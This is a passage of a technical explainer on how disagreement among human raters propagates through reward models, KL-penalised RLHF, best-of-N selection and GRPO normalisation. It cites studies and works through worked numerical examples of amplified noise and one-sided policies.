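It is less clear how often cycles occur in real preference data. In a simulation by Liu, Long and colleagues, about 6% of the possible ways to divide raters among the six rankings of three answers produced a cycle. They also prove that the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of answers grows, if each rater's ranking is an independent random draw that gives no answer an overwhelming advantage. Real raters agree more than this assumes, since nearly everyone ranks gibberish last.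 A cycle among thousands of possible answers may also involve only mediocre ones.

### Reward models are decisive about divisive pairs

Zhang and colleagues, who found that most split votes reflected differences of taste, also tested what reward models learn from those votes. They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, on the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets, using either combined labels or every individual label. They compared the gaps between the two responses' scores on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. If a reward model reflected the raters' views, the gap would be wider where they agreed than where they split.

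One reward model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined helpfulness ratings, scored the two answers in a pair almost as far apart when raters were divided as when they agreed. The average gap was 1.57 points when no rater opposed the majority's choice, and 1.34 when some raters significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other. It was 0.86 when most raters called the pair a tie.

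Training on every label made the models less confident overall, including on pairs where raters agreed. On those pairs in MultiPref, the average probability that the Bradley–Terry model gave to the response it scored higher fell from 0.79 to 0.67. The size of the gap between the two scores still wasn't a useful predictor of disagreement, probably because divisive pairs often differ in an obvious way, such as length. If raters on average slightly favour longer answers, a model that gives each answer a single score will reward length on every pair, including those where raters disagree about it.

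Larger models had a similar problem with ties. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a 27-billion-parameter reward model, gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.84 on MultiPref pairs where raters agreed and 0.76 on pairs that most raters called a tie.

### Predicting the spread as well as the average

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer. Their main version predicts the mean and variance of a normal distribution, so the difference between two answers' scores is also normally distributed. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and variances until the predicted shares of these verdicts match the raters' votes.

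Suppose two answers have the same mean score, so an ordinary reward model would give them equal rewards. If the difference in scores has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of raters will call a tie and almost nobody will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call a tie, while 23% will significantly prefer the first answer and 23% the second. The model can therefore distinguish raters who agree that two answers are equal from raters who are sharply split.

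The researchers used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the models found divisive pairs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen divisive pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen pair without such disagreement. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. They treated a narrow gap between the two responses' rewards as the sign of disagreement, and for the mean-and-variance model they measured that gap relative to the predicted spread.

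| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, combined labels | 0.458 | 0.482 | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Mean and variance | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| Distribution over ratings from 1 to 5 | – | 0.648 | – | 65.9% |

The ordinary models' AUROC was slightly below chance. The best distributional model on each dataset improved it by about 0.16, with little or no loss of accuracy. An AUROC of 0.65 is still low for a detector, because it means the wrong pair is ranked higher about a third of the time. But the detector's top-ranked results can be useful. When the researchers used the ratings model to find the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test built from real users' requests, 21 of the top 50 involved a choice between complying and refusing,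 and another 8 were underspecified.

### Retraining gives different scores

Even with the labels fixed, an answer's score depends on the training run. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) compared ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings. Their scores for the same correct answer about who created Superman varied widely. On each of four benchmark sets, the median variance of the ten scores was above 3.8, a standard deviation of about two points. In a Bradley–Terry model, a two-point gap means the higher-scoring answer is preferred with 88% probability. The gaps between good and bad answers also varied, so different zero points don't fully explain the differences in scores.

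The ten models were less independent than this description suggests. They shared one language model, which the researchers trained first and then froze, and differed only in the final layer that turns its output into a score. The researchers trained those layers for half a pass through the data, so some of the variation may come from their random starting values. Ten separate models might differ by more or less.

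To show why the variation matters, Banerjee and colleagues constructed an example with three answers, each of which the starting policy chooses a third of the time. The worst answer has by far the least certain score, so noise sometimes gives it the highest score. They drew 1,000 sets of noisy scores and optimised a policy against each. When the optimiser ignored the uncertainty, the policy had a 39% chance of ending up worse than the starting policy, measured by the true rewards. When it took the uncertainty into account, the chance was 0.15%. The example favours accounting for uncertainty because the most uncertain answer is also the worst. If that answer were the best, the same method would make the policy less likely to choose it.

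The method of Banerjee and colleagues changes the KL penalty. For each answer, training weighs the estimated reward r̂ against a penalty in which the variance of the answer's score, σ², takes the place of the constant β:

$$\hat r(x,y) \;-\; \sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The penalty for doubling the probability of an answer is then 0.69 points if its variance is 1 and 2.77 points if its variance is 4. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability. A has an estimated reward of 1.2 and a variance of 4, while B has a reward of 1.0 and a variance of 1. With β = 1, the best policy chooses A 55% of the time under the ordinary penalty, but about 27% of the time under the variance penalty. The logarithm is negative for an answer that the policy makes less likely, so the penalty becomes a bonus for moving away from uncertain answers.

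In experiments with real language models, the penalty made results more reliable but no better on average. The researchers trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small, older model, with each kind of penalty and used a larger reward model to approximate true quality. The share of copies that ended up worse than the starting model fell from 29% to 5%, while the average reward did not change significantly. In six other tests, a language model gave a range of plausible scores for each answer, and the midpoint counted as the true score. The risk fell in all six, from 36% to 7% in the best case and from 29% to 24% in the weakest.

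Variation between reward models does not measure disagreement between people. With enough labels on the two-camp pair, all ten models would settle on 54.5%, and the variance between them would be close to zero. In the earlier work, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference data, in different random orders. On the near-tie about a running routine, the score gap averaged 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.22, so the models consistently scored the two answers as about equal. When one answer refused to give out a singer's home address and the other supplied it, the gap averaged 9.16 with a standard deviation of 0.99. A penalty based on this variation would be larger for the clear case than for the near-tie.

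### How noisy are public datasets?

Wang and colleagues also used their ten models to look for bad labels. On about 25% of the training pairs, the average score was higher for the answer the rater had rejected, even though the models had trained on that label. The researchers then used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to judge a separate validation set. Its judgments matched the recorded label on 96% of the 500 pairs where the ten models' average scores most strongly favoured the labelled answer, 54% of those where the two answers scored about the same, and 16% of those where the scores most strongly favoured the rejected answer.

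Many of the opposed labels are probably mistakes. A reward model trained only on pairs with these labels did worse than guessing on the validation set, and flipping the labels improved its performance. But GPT-4 and the ten models may be biased toward the majority's preferences, in which case they would also score against labels that reflect a minority's considered choices.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated the noise in five datasets with Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels likely to be wrong:

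| Dataset | Source of labels | Labelled examples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

If the flagged labels in SHP, a collection of preferences between Reddit replies, were all random flips, even a unanimous preference would appear as 52 to 48, leaving almost no usable signal. But some flagged labels may be correct, because Pan and colleagues score each answer separately. That suits HelpSteer, whose raters graded individual answers. HH-RLHF records only which of two answers was better, so a good answer that lost to a slightly better one can look mislabelled. This probably explains some of the difference between the datasets, and may also help explain why the estimate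 for HH-RLHF is well above the 25% of pairs on which the ten reward models opposed the label.

Both methods treat a label as suspect when it conflicts with the pattern in the rest of the data. If nine out of ten raters prefer A, the methods can't distinguish the tenth rater's considered preference for B from a mistake.

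## Why can a near-even split among raters end in one-sided or arbitrary behaviour?

When raters split almost evenly between two answers, a well-fitted reward model gives both almost the same score. With the settings developers normally use, the best policy still gives one of them most of the time, and which one can depend on who happened to be rating.

### How a small gap becomes a large one

Training looks for the policy with the highest average reward after subtracting the KL penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives that policy in a few lines. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is

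$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where the probabilities π(y) must add up to one. At the maximum, shifting a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another can't change the total. That requires r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to be the same for every answer, and rearranging gives

$$\pi^*(y)\;=\;\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

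Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. The objective is strictly concave for any β above zero, as *Advantage Matching* (2026) points out, so there is only one best policy.

For two answers A and B, dividing one probability by the other removes Z:

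$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}\;=\;\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\;e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, if a share p of raters prefers A, the score gap is ln(p/(1−p)). If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the final odds of A against B are then

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive an equivalent formula and give the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1. Training therefore raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100.

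| Raters who prefer A | Policy gives A at β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 54.5% | 54.5% | 59% | 86% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

In the previous section, the two opposed camps produced a 54.5% share for A. At β = 0.1, the policy would give A 86% of the time, although 45% of the raters belong to the camp that nearly always picks B. The arithmetic is the same if A and B are two kinds of answer, such as refusing and complying, as long as all answers of one kind get the same score.

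The effect is no weaker with more than two options. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education, 15% a basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the scores reproduce those shares, a policy that starts out equally likely to recommend each option and is trained at β = 0.1 ends up recommending a higher minimum wage 99.996% of the time.

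The table assumes that the reference model starts out equally likely to give either answer, that the scores match the raters' log-odds, and that training reaches its optimum. The first assumption is often wrong. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, drew pairs of answers to the same prompt and found that the reference model usually assigned one a far higher probability than the other. They suspect that length is the cause, because the probability of a text is a product with one factor per token (a word or part of a word), so longer texts tend to be much less likely.

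Even at β = 1, the policy doesn't match the split among raters if the reference model already favours one answer. If 60% of raters prefer A but the reference model favours B by 90 to 10, the policy gives A only 14% of the time. At β = 0.1 it gives A 86% of the time, in line with the majority. But if only 52% of raters prefer A, the policy at β = 0.1 gives A just 20% of the time. At that β, the reference model's 90–10 preference for B cancels out a 55.5–44.5 split among raters in favour of A, so the policy still favours B when the majority for A is smaller than that.

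The second assumption can fail in either direction. Random mistakes by raters shrink the gaps, which makes the policy less one-sided than the table suggests. But reward models can also be far too confident about ties. The Skywork model's average probability of 0.76 on pairs that most raters had called a tie becomes 99.999% in the policy at β = 0.1. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) finds that many popular reward models are highly "oversensitive", though they are good at telling better answers from worse ones. Grouping similar scores together, so that small differences no longer counted, produced better policies, but this was tested on only one base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

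### Asking 25 people

Training amplifies sampling accidents just as it amplifies real preferences. Suppose people overall are split 50–50 between A and B, and a developer asks 25 of them and sets the score gap to match their votes exactly. Because 25 is an odd number, either A or B will get more votes and therefore a higher score, even though people overall don't favour either one.

| Vote | Chance of this result | Policy gives the winner at β = 0.1 |
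|---|---|---|
| 13 to 12 | 31% | 69% |
| 14 to 11 | 27% | 92% |
| 15 to 10, or more lopsided | 42% | at least 98% |

If the public is evenly split between two answers, a second panel of 25 raters would disagree with the first half the time. If two companies each used their own panel, there would be a 9% chance that their models gave opposite answers, each at least 98% of the time. Even if 54.5% of people preferred A, about a third of panels of this size would favour B.

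Larger panels reduce this lopsidedness only slowly. To be 95% sure that the policy ends up no more lopsided than 60–40 on a question that truly divides people evenly, the developer would need about 100 raters at β = 1 and more than 9,000 at β = 0.1. The number grows with 1/β² because the policy magnifies the sampling error by 1/β, and that error shrinks only with the square root of the panel size.

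The example exaggerates the effect of one panel's votes on one pair. A real reward model scores every answer to every prompt with the same set of weights, so a chance result on a single pair hardly affects it. But it can learn a chance pattern across many pairs. Suppose 1,000 pairs differ mainly in length, raters don't care about length, and each pair has one label. By chance, the share of labels favouring the longer answer will typically differ from 50% by about 1.6 percentage points. If the reward model learns a 51.6% preference for longer answers, the policy will give the longer answer about 65% of the time at β = 0.1.

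That is much milder than 98%, but it applies in the same direction to every prompt of this kind, whereas separate accidental leans on each prompt would have cancelled out overall. Halpern and colleagues stress that a reward model has to generalise from the sampled answers, prompts and raters to ones it has never seen, and an accidental lean generalises too.

Sharing weights doesn't make the score of an individual near-tie reliable either. For the near-tie about a running routine, the score gap had a standard deviation of 0.22 across Wang and colleagues' ten reward models. At β = 0.1, a gap of that size becomes a 90–10 split. The order in which the reward model saw its examples could therefore determine which reply the policy usually gives.

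### The policy cliff

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) traces such reversals to the mathematics of maximising a reward. Its central result concerns training without a KL penalty. Suppose answers A and B both score 1.000. The best achievable average reward is 1.000, and a policy that always gives A achieves it. If B's score rises to 1.001, the best achievable average reward rises by only 0.001, but the only policy that achieves it always gives B.

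Xu proves both claims for answers that the model writes one token at a time. The long-run value of choosing a token is its immediate reward plus γ times the best value available afterwards, where γ is a discount factor below one. If no immediate reward changes by more than δ, the current step can change this long-run value by at most δ, the next step by γδ, the one after by γ²δ, and so on. These changes add up to at most δ/(1−γ), so a small change in the reward produces a proportionally small change in the value the best policy can achieve.

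The proof that the policy itself can jump goes as follows:

1. Start from a reward under which two tokens, at the same point in a text, are tied for the highest long-run value. The policy picks the first.
2. Add a tiny amount ε to the long-run value of the second token and nothing to any other token in the tie.
3. Work backwards to the immediate rewards that would produce exactly these new values. This is always possible, because the immediate reward is the long-run value minus the discounted best value of what follows.
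4. Check that the new rewards are close to the old ones. They differ by at most ε(1+γ).
5. Under the new rewards the second token is the only best choice, so the policy has to switch to it completely. This holds for every ε above zero, so making the change in reward smaller never makes the jump smaller.

Breaking ties at random doesn't remove the jump. If m tokens tie and the policy picks each equally often, any bonus for one of them, however small, moves (m−1)/m of the probability to it, which is half for two tokens and 90% for ten. If one choice is clearly best, small changes in reward don't change the best policy. Ties are common in language because many words can continue a sentence equally well. A verifier also creates ties by giving every correct answer the same reward.

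The theorem doesn't determine which of several tied answers training will reach. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) show in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that this depends on the starting probabilities, because training without a penalty pushes each answer in proportion to its current probability times its advantage. Suppose A and B both score 1 and C scores 0, and the policy gives them 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.7, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.3. But the push on A is 0.12 and the push on B is only 0.09, so A's lead grows even though B is just as good. In a test on a grid with four equally rewarded regions, a standard algorithm put most of its probability on one region, even with a bonus for exploring.

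Sinha and colleagues' claim that this collapse is inevitable, and that a KL penalty merely opposes it, seems too strong. The drift slows as C disappears, because the advantage of A and B shrinks with it. The best policy under a KL penalty also keeps the odds between two equally scored answers where the reference model had them, here at 4 to 3. If training reaches that policy, the penalty prevents the collapse.

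### Several rewards at once

When developers combine several rewards, two choices can tie on the combined reward. Xu models this reward as a weighted average whose weights depend on the prompt, and proves that the same jumps occur whenever two choices tie. The proof assumes that the weights stay fixed while the rewards change.

Such ties can occur even when the two responses' scores differ clearly on each reward. Suppose a refusal scores 0.9 for safety and 0.3 for helpfulness, while a full answer scores 0.5 and 0.7. With equal weights, both average 0.6. Raising the weight on safety from 0.50 to 0.51 puts the refusal ahead by 0.008, and without a penalty the best policy would then always refuse.

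Xu tested how sensitive such training is by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter model that handles text and images. The prompts fell into three classes (safety, human values and general), each with its own reward model. Model-1 and Model-2 were trained on the same prompts in the same proportions, and the only difference was a slight change to the safety reward model. Model-3 used the same reward models as Model-1, but Xu removed about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Both changes led to large differences in performance on safety and human-values benchmarks outside the training data.

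The experiment with the ambiguous prompts is more relevant here because it suggests that a few hundred cases on which people struggle to agree can affect a very large model's behaviour well beyond those cases. Neither comparison is strong evidence for the theorem, though. Xu doesn't measure how much the safety reward changed. Xu also describes no repeat runs with identical settings, so ordinary variation between training runs might explain some of the differences. Removing prompts changes the training data as well as the reward. Xu acknowledges that the theory still lacks systematic empirical tests.

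Most of the other evidence that Xu collects involves large changes to the reward, which could alter behaviour without any cliff. For example, Aggarwal and Welleck trained a model to control how long it reasons by giving a reward of one for a correct answer and subtracting 0.0003 for every token above or below the requested length. The model learned to hit the requested length and still did well on mathematics problems. Xu treats the penalty as a deliberate tie-breaker between equally correct answers, which shows that a sharp response to the reward can be useful. But missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, which is a large change.

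### How penalties turn the cliff into a slope

Xu also proves that adding an entropy bonus removes the jumps. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability, and the bonus, with strength α, rewards the policy for staying varied. Two tied tokens then get equal probability, and a small change in their values moves that probability only slightly. If no reward changes by more than δ, the share of probability that moves at any point in the text is at most

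$$\frac{\delta}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}$$

For a single choice with nothing after it, γ is zero. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, at most 5% of the probability moves. The guarantee is much weaker for long texts. With γ = 0.99, the same formula gives 500%, which sets no limit because it is above 100%.

The ordinary KL penalty has a similar effect, because it contains an entropy bonus. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits it into two parts: the policy's entropy, and a term that favours answers the reference model finds likely. A simple bound follows from the formula for the best policy. The log-odds between two answers equal their log-odds in the reference model plus (r_A − r_B)/β. If no score changes by more than δ, the gap changes by at most 2δ, so the log-odds of any two answers move by at most

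$$\frac{2\delta}{\beta}$$

If a policy gives two answers equally often, and one answer's score then rises by 0.05 while the other's falls by 0.05, the first answer's share rises from 50% to 52.5% at β = 1, to 73% at β = 0.1, and to 99.995% at β = 0.01. With any penalty, the share changes continuously with the scores, but with a small penalty it changes so steeply that a developer would hardly notice the difference from a sudden jump.

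*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* correctly concludes that a KL penalty prevents "mode collapse", since every answer the reference model might give keeps some probability. But that probability can be too small to matter in practice. In the table's 80–20 case at β = 0.1, a user would have to ask about a million times to see the minority's answer once.

Changing the form of the KL penalty helps only somewhat. The usual penalty averages over the policy's answers, while a "forward" version averages over the reference model's answers and so penalises the policy for dropping any of them. With equal starting probabilities and β = 0.1, a 60–40 split among raters becomes an 89–11 split in the policy under the forward penalty, instead of 98–2. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the forward version also puts nearly all the probability on one strategy once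 the reward gap is large enough relative to β.

Slocum and colleagues propose weighting the two parts of the KL penalty separately, using α for entropy and β for closeness to the reference model. The raters' odds are then raised to the power 1/α instead of 1/β. At α = 1 the policy reproduces the raters' split, apart from the reference model's influence, while β can stay small. In their experiments, values of α between the usual setting and 1 worked best. More entropy made answers more varied, but eventually made them worse.

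Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of strength one, which in theory makes the policy match the reward model's preferences exactly. A small model, OPT-1.3B, then produced near-gibberish, with a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable each token is) of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the ordinary penalty. Meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible ones, so giving each a little probability adds up. They fixed this by applying the entropy bonus only to answers that were reasonably likely under the reference model. This reduced the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B, compared with ordinary training.

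Matching the raters' split isn't always desirable, however. A policy that preserves a 52–48 split will also, 10% of the time, give an answer that 90% of raters reject. If the dissenting 10% made mistakes, the policy should ignore them, and a small β does that much as a majority vote would. Slocum and colleagues suggest this may be why quality fell at high α in their tests. They used data from HH-RLHF, where they attribute much of the disagreement to random error. How much a developer should sharpen the raters' preferences depends on why the raters disagreed.

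### Does real training go that far?

The odds table describes where training would end if it ran to completion. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) notes that practical algorithms approximate the formula when they run close to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model. The approximation may be worst for near-ties. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a policy's answers all get similar rewards, the objective is nearly flat and training can be extremely slow, however accurate the reward model is.

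In the simplest case, with two answers that the policy starts out equally likely to give, its log-odds initially grow in proportion to the score gap, so stopping early has much the same effect as a larger β. If training stops once it has multiplied the raters' log-odds by 3 instead of 10, a 60% majority becomes 77% instead of 98%, and 54.5% becomes 63% instead of 86%. Xiao and colleagues agree that early stopping reduces the distortion, but note that the policy is still moving toward a one-sided target, so every additional step makes the distortion worse.

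There is evidence that real models become largely, though not completely, one-sided. Slocum and colleagues trained a model with DPO, which learns directly from comparisons, and asked it for 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The stories often used the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship, though raters presumably had no strong views on the name. Training on the same data with a larger entropy term produced more varied stories, so the repetition can't come from the data alone. In multiple-choice tests, the DPO model was also more overconfident than the model it started from.

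### When does an arbitrary choice matter?

One-sided behaviour after a near-even split is often harmless. If two answers are equally good, a user loses nothing when the model always gives the same one. Xu's result about the best achievable value supports this, because near a tie a small error in the reward can change the policy completely while barely lowering the reward it achieves. A developer who tracks only the average reward would conclude that nothing is wrong, which may be correct.

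But if the reward leaves something out, answers with equal reward may differ in quality. Xu cites tests by Fu and colleagues in which training for correct mathematical answers raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 14% to 28%. The share of its answers that met all of the user's other requirements, such as length or format, fell from 16% to 10%. A correct answer earned the same reward whether or not it followed those instructions, so the reward didn't favour the answers that did.

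Variety can also be useful in itself. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a hard geometry problem that only coordinates can solve. If 60% of the preferred solutions in the training data use classical constructions, the policy may try those every time and never succeed. They also tested models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. With 128 attempts at the hardest problems, the model with more entropy did 10% better than the one trained with ordinary DPO, but ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

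Similar prompts can also get opposite treatment. Suppose two people ask the same borderline medical question in different words, and noise in the reward model scores a direct answer 0.2 points above the alternative for one wording and 0.2 points below it for the other. At β = 0.1, the first person gets a direct answer 88% of the time and the second 12%. Both replies may be acceptable, but nothing justifies the difference in treatment. Close paraphrases will usually get similar scores because a reward model shares its weights across prompts, so the risk is greater for questions that raise the same issue in different settings.

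This problem is most serious for contested safety questions, where a tied average may hide strong views on both sides. If one side wins by a few votes, the model will apply that side's view to nearly every user. A later version trained on a new panel's ratings may do the opposite, even though nobody decided to change the policy. Reproducing the split in the model's behaviour would be no better, because a model that refused a dangerous request half the time would give a persistent user the answer after about two attempts.

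## How does ranking several sampled answers against each other magnify noise?

The exponential reweighting in the previous section describes where training would end up. At each training step, the algorithm updates the model based on how a handful of sampled answers rank against each other. One answer always ranks first, even when the answers are equally good and only noise separates them.

### Picking the best of several answers

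In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. Developers use it to choose a reply for a user and to choose answers for the model to imitate in further training.

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat an answer's reward as its true quality plus noise. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, the rewards have a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-ranked of 16 answers scores about 2.5 points above the average answer. Only about 1.25 points of that lead come from better quality, and the rest comes from the reward model overrating the answer.

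In general, if quality has variance σ_q² and noise has variance σ_ε², the share of the winner's lead that reflects real quality is on average

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

| Standard deviation of quality | Standard deviation of noise | Winner's lead in reward, best of 16 | Winner's lead in quality | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 80% |
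| 1 | 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.97 | 0.39 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.77 | 0.02 | 1% |

As the answers approach a tie, the real share goes to zero, but the winner's lead in reward levels off at 1.77. Someone who saw only the scores would think the selection was working almost as well as before. Drawing more samples does not raise the real share. With equal variances, the best of 256 answers scores about 4 points above the mean, but its actual quality is about 2 points above the mean.

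This share is the intraclass correlation for a single rater. It was 0.087 for the three psychiatrists who scored how clearly an answer states the limits of an AI. If one of them scored 16 answers, the highest-scoring answer would keep less than a tenth of its lead in the average score of a large panel. The share would probably be even lower in practice, because the psychiatrists scored answers from four models to many different prompts, and 16 answers from one model to one prompt would be more alike.

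Selecting answers by noisy rewards is riskiest when the top-ranked answer becomes training data, because the model then learns to imitate whatever distinguished that answer from the others, including features the reward model scored highly by accident.

### How GRPO turns rewards into advantages

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) makes a similar comparison at every training step. Researchers at DeepSeek introduced it in 2024, and many developers now use it or a close variant. It follows the usual cycle of sampling a group of answers, often eight, scoring them and subtracting the group's average reward from each score. It then adds a step, dividing each result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards to get the advantage. A cap limits how far one update can change the policy.

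For an answer with reward r_i, the advantage is therefore

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

The division removes all information about how large the differences in reward were:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Near-tie:** reward | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| After subtracting the mean | +0.01 | 0 | 0 | −0.01 |
| After dividing by the standard deviation | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
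| **Clear difference:** reward | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| After subtracting the mean | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| After dividing by the standard deviation | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

Dividing by the standard deviation makes a lead of 0.01 train the model as strongly as a lead of 0.5. Without the division, the larger lead would have 50 times the effect. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but a typical value of 0.0001 lowers the near-tie's advantages only from 1.41 to 1.39.

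Dividing by each group's standard deviation gives every group whose scores differ at all the same total squared advantage, so near-ties make up a much larger part of each update. Suppose a batch has 50 prompts whose answers clearly differ in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 50 whose answers are equally good. The reward model adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to every score. If the algorithm only subtracts the group mean, noise makes up about 2% of the batch's total squared advantage. If it also divides by the standard deviation, the 50 ties count as much as the 50 clear cases, and noise makes up about half.

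Li, Zhang and colleagues make the same argument in general terms. The variance of a group's rewards is roughly the variance in quality plus the variance of the noise, and the division scales this sum to one regardless of how much of it is noise. They conclude that the division helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together.

Subtracting the mean is much less controversial. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that it is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to comparing each answer with the average of the others, which leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm, subtracts the mean but leaves out the division.

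Bay and Yearick analyse rewards that can only be 1 or 0, such as a verifier's. Here no two rewards can differ by just 0.01. If k of G answers pass, the standard deviation is

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

With eight answers, the standard deviation ranges from 0.33, when one passes or one fails, to 0.5, when half pass. Dividing by it can therefore change the relative weight of two groups by a factor of at most about 1.5, compared with 50 in the table. If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, there is no update. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that the division still increases the very easy and very hard problems' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%.

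They also prove that the size of GRPO's update on such a group is proportional to the standard deviation, so an evenly split group moves the model most. They call the standard deviation the prompt's "learning signal", which is a fair description when the marks are correct. But if eight answers are equally good and the grader in effect marks each by coin toss, the group will usually split almost evenly and produce close to the largest possible update, consisting entirely of noise.

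### Training with and without the division

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 prompts from real users and a Bradley–Terry reward model. Removing the division raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares answers with those of a reference model, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a set of creative-writing prompts. It made little difference on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards.

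This pattern fits the noise argument, but the experiment didn't measure the reward model's noise. Dropping the division also changes the size of the advantages relative to the KL penalty, which could account for some of the gain. The division explains little of the variety lost in training. On a test that counts how many of a model's answers to one prompt differ in meaning, the score was 5.28 before training, 2.08 after ordinary GRPO and 2.28 after GRPO without the division.

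Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) prove a bound in *RAGEN-2* that helps explain why not dividing rewards by their standard deviation offers some protection against noise. If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, the part of the update that comes from the reward is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a near-tie can't push the model far. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels it from the bound, which then no longer shrinks when rewards are nearly tied.

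The researchers also measured the updates in models trained to carry out tasks over several steps. They sorted prompts into six equal groups by reward variance. The part of the update due to the reward grew with the variance, but it was still substantial where the variance was near zero, even though it carried almost no useful information there. The part due to the KL penalty and the entropy bonus was about the same size in all six groups, so it dominated the update for prompts whose answers received nearly equal rewards. Wang, Gui and colleagues argue that this leads to "template collapse", in which a model's reasoning looks varied but hardly depends on the problem.

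Their remedy is to train, at each step, only on the prompts with the highest reward variance. This improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and running code. It should work best where high variance means that some attempts succeeded and others failed. If the grader picked at random between answers of nearly equal quality, the same filter would favour prompts with such answers, because their rewards would vary the most.

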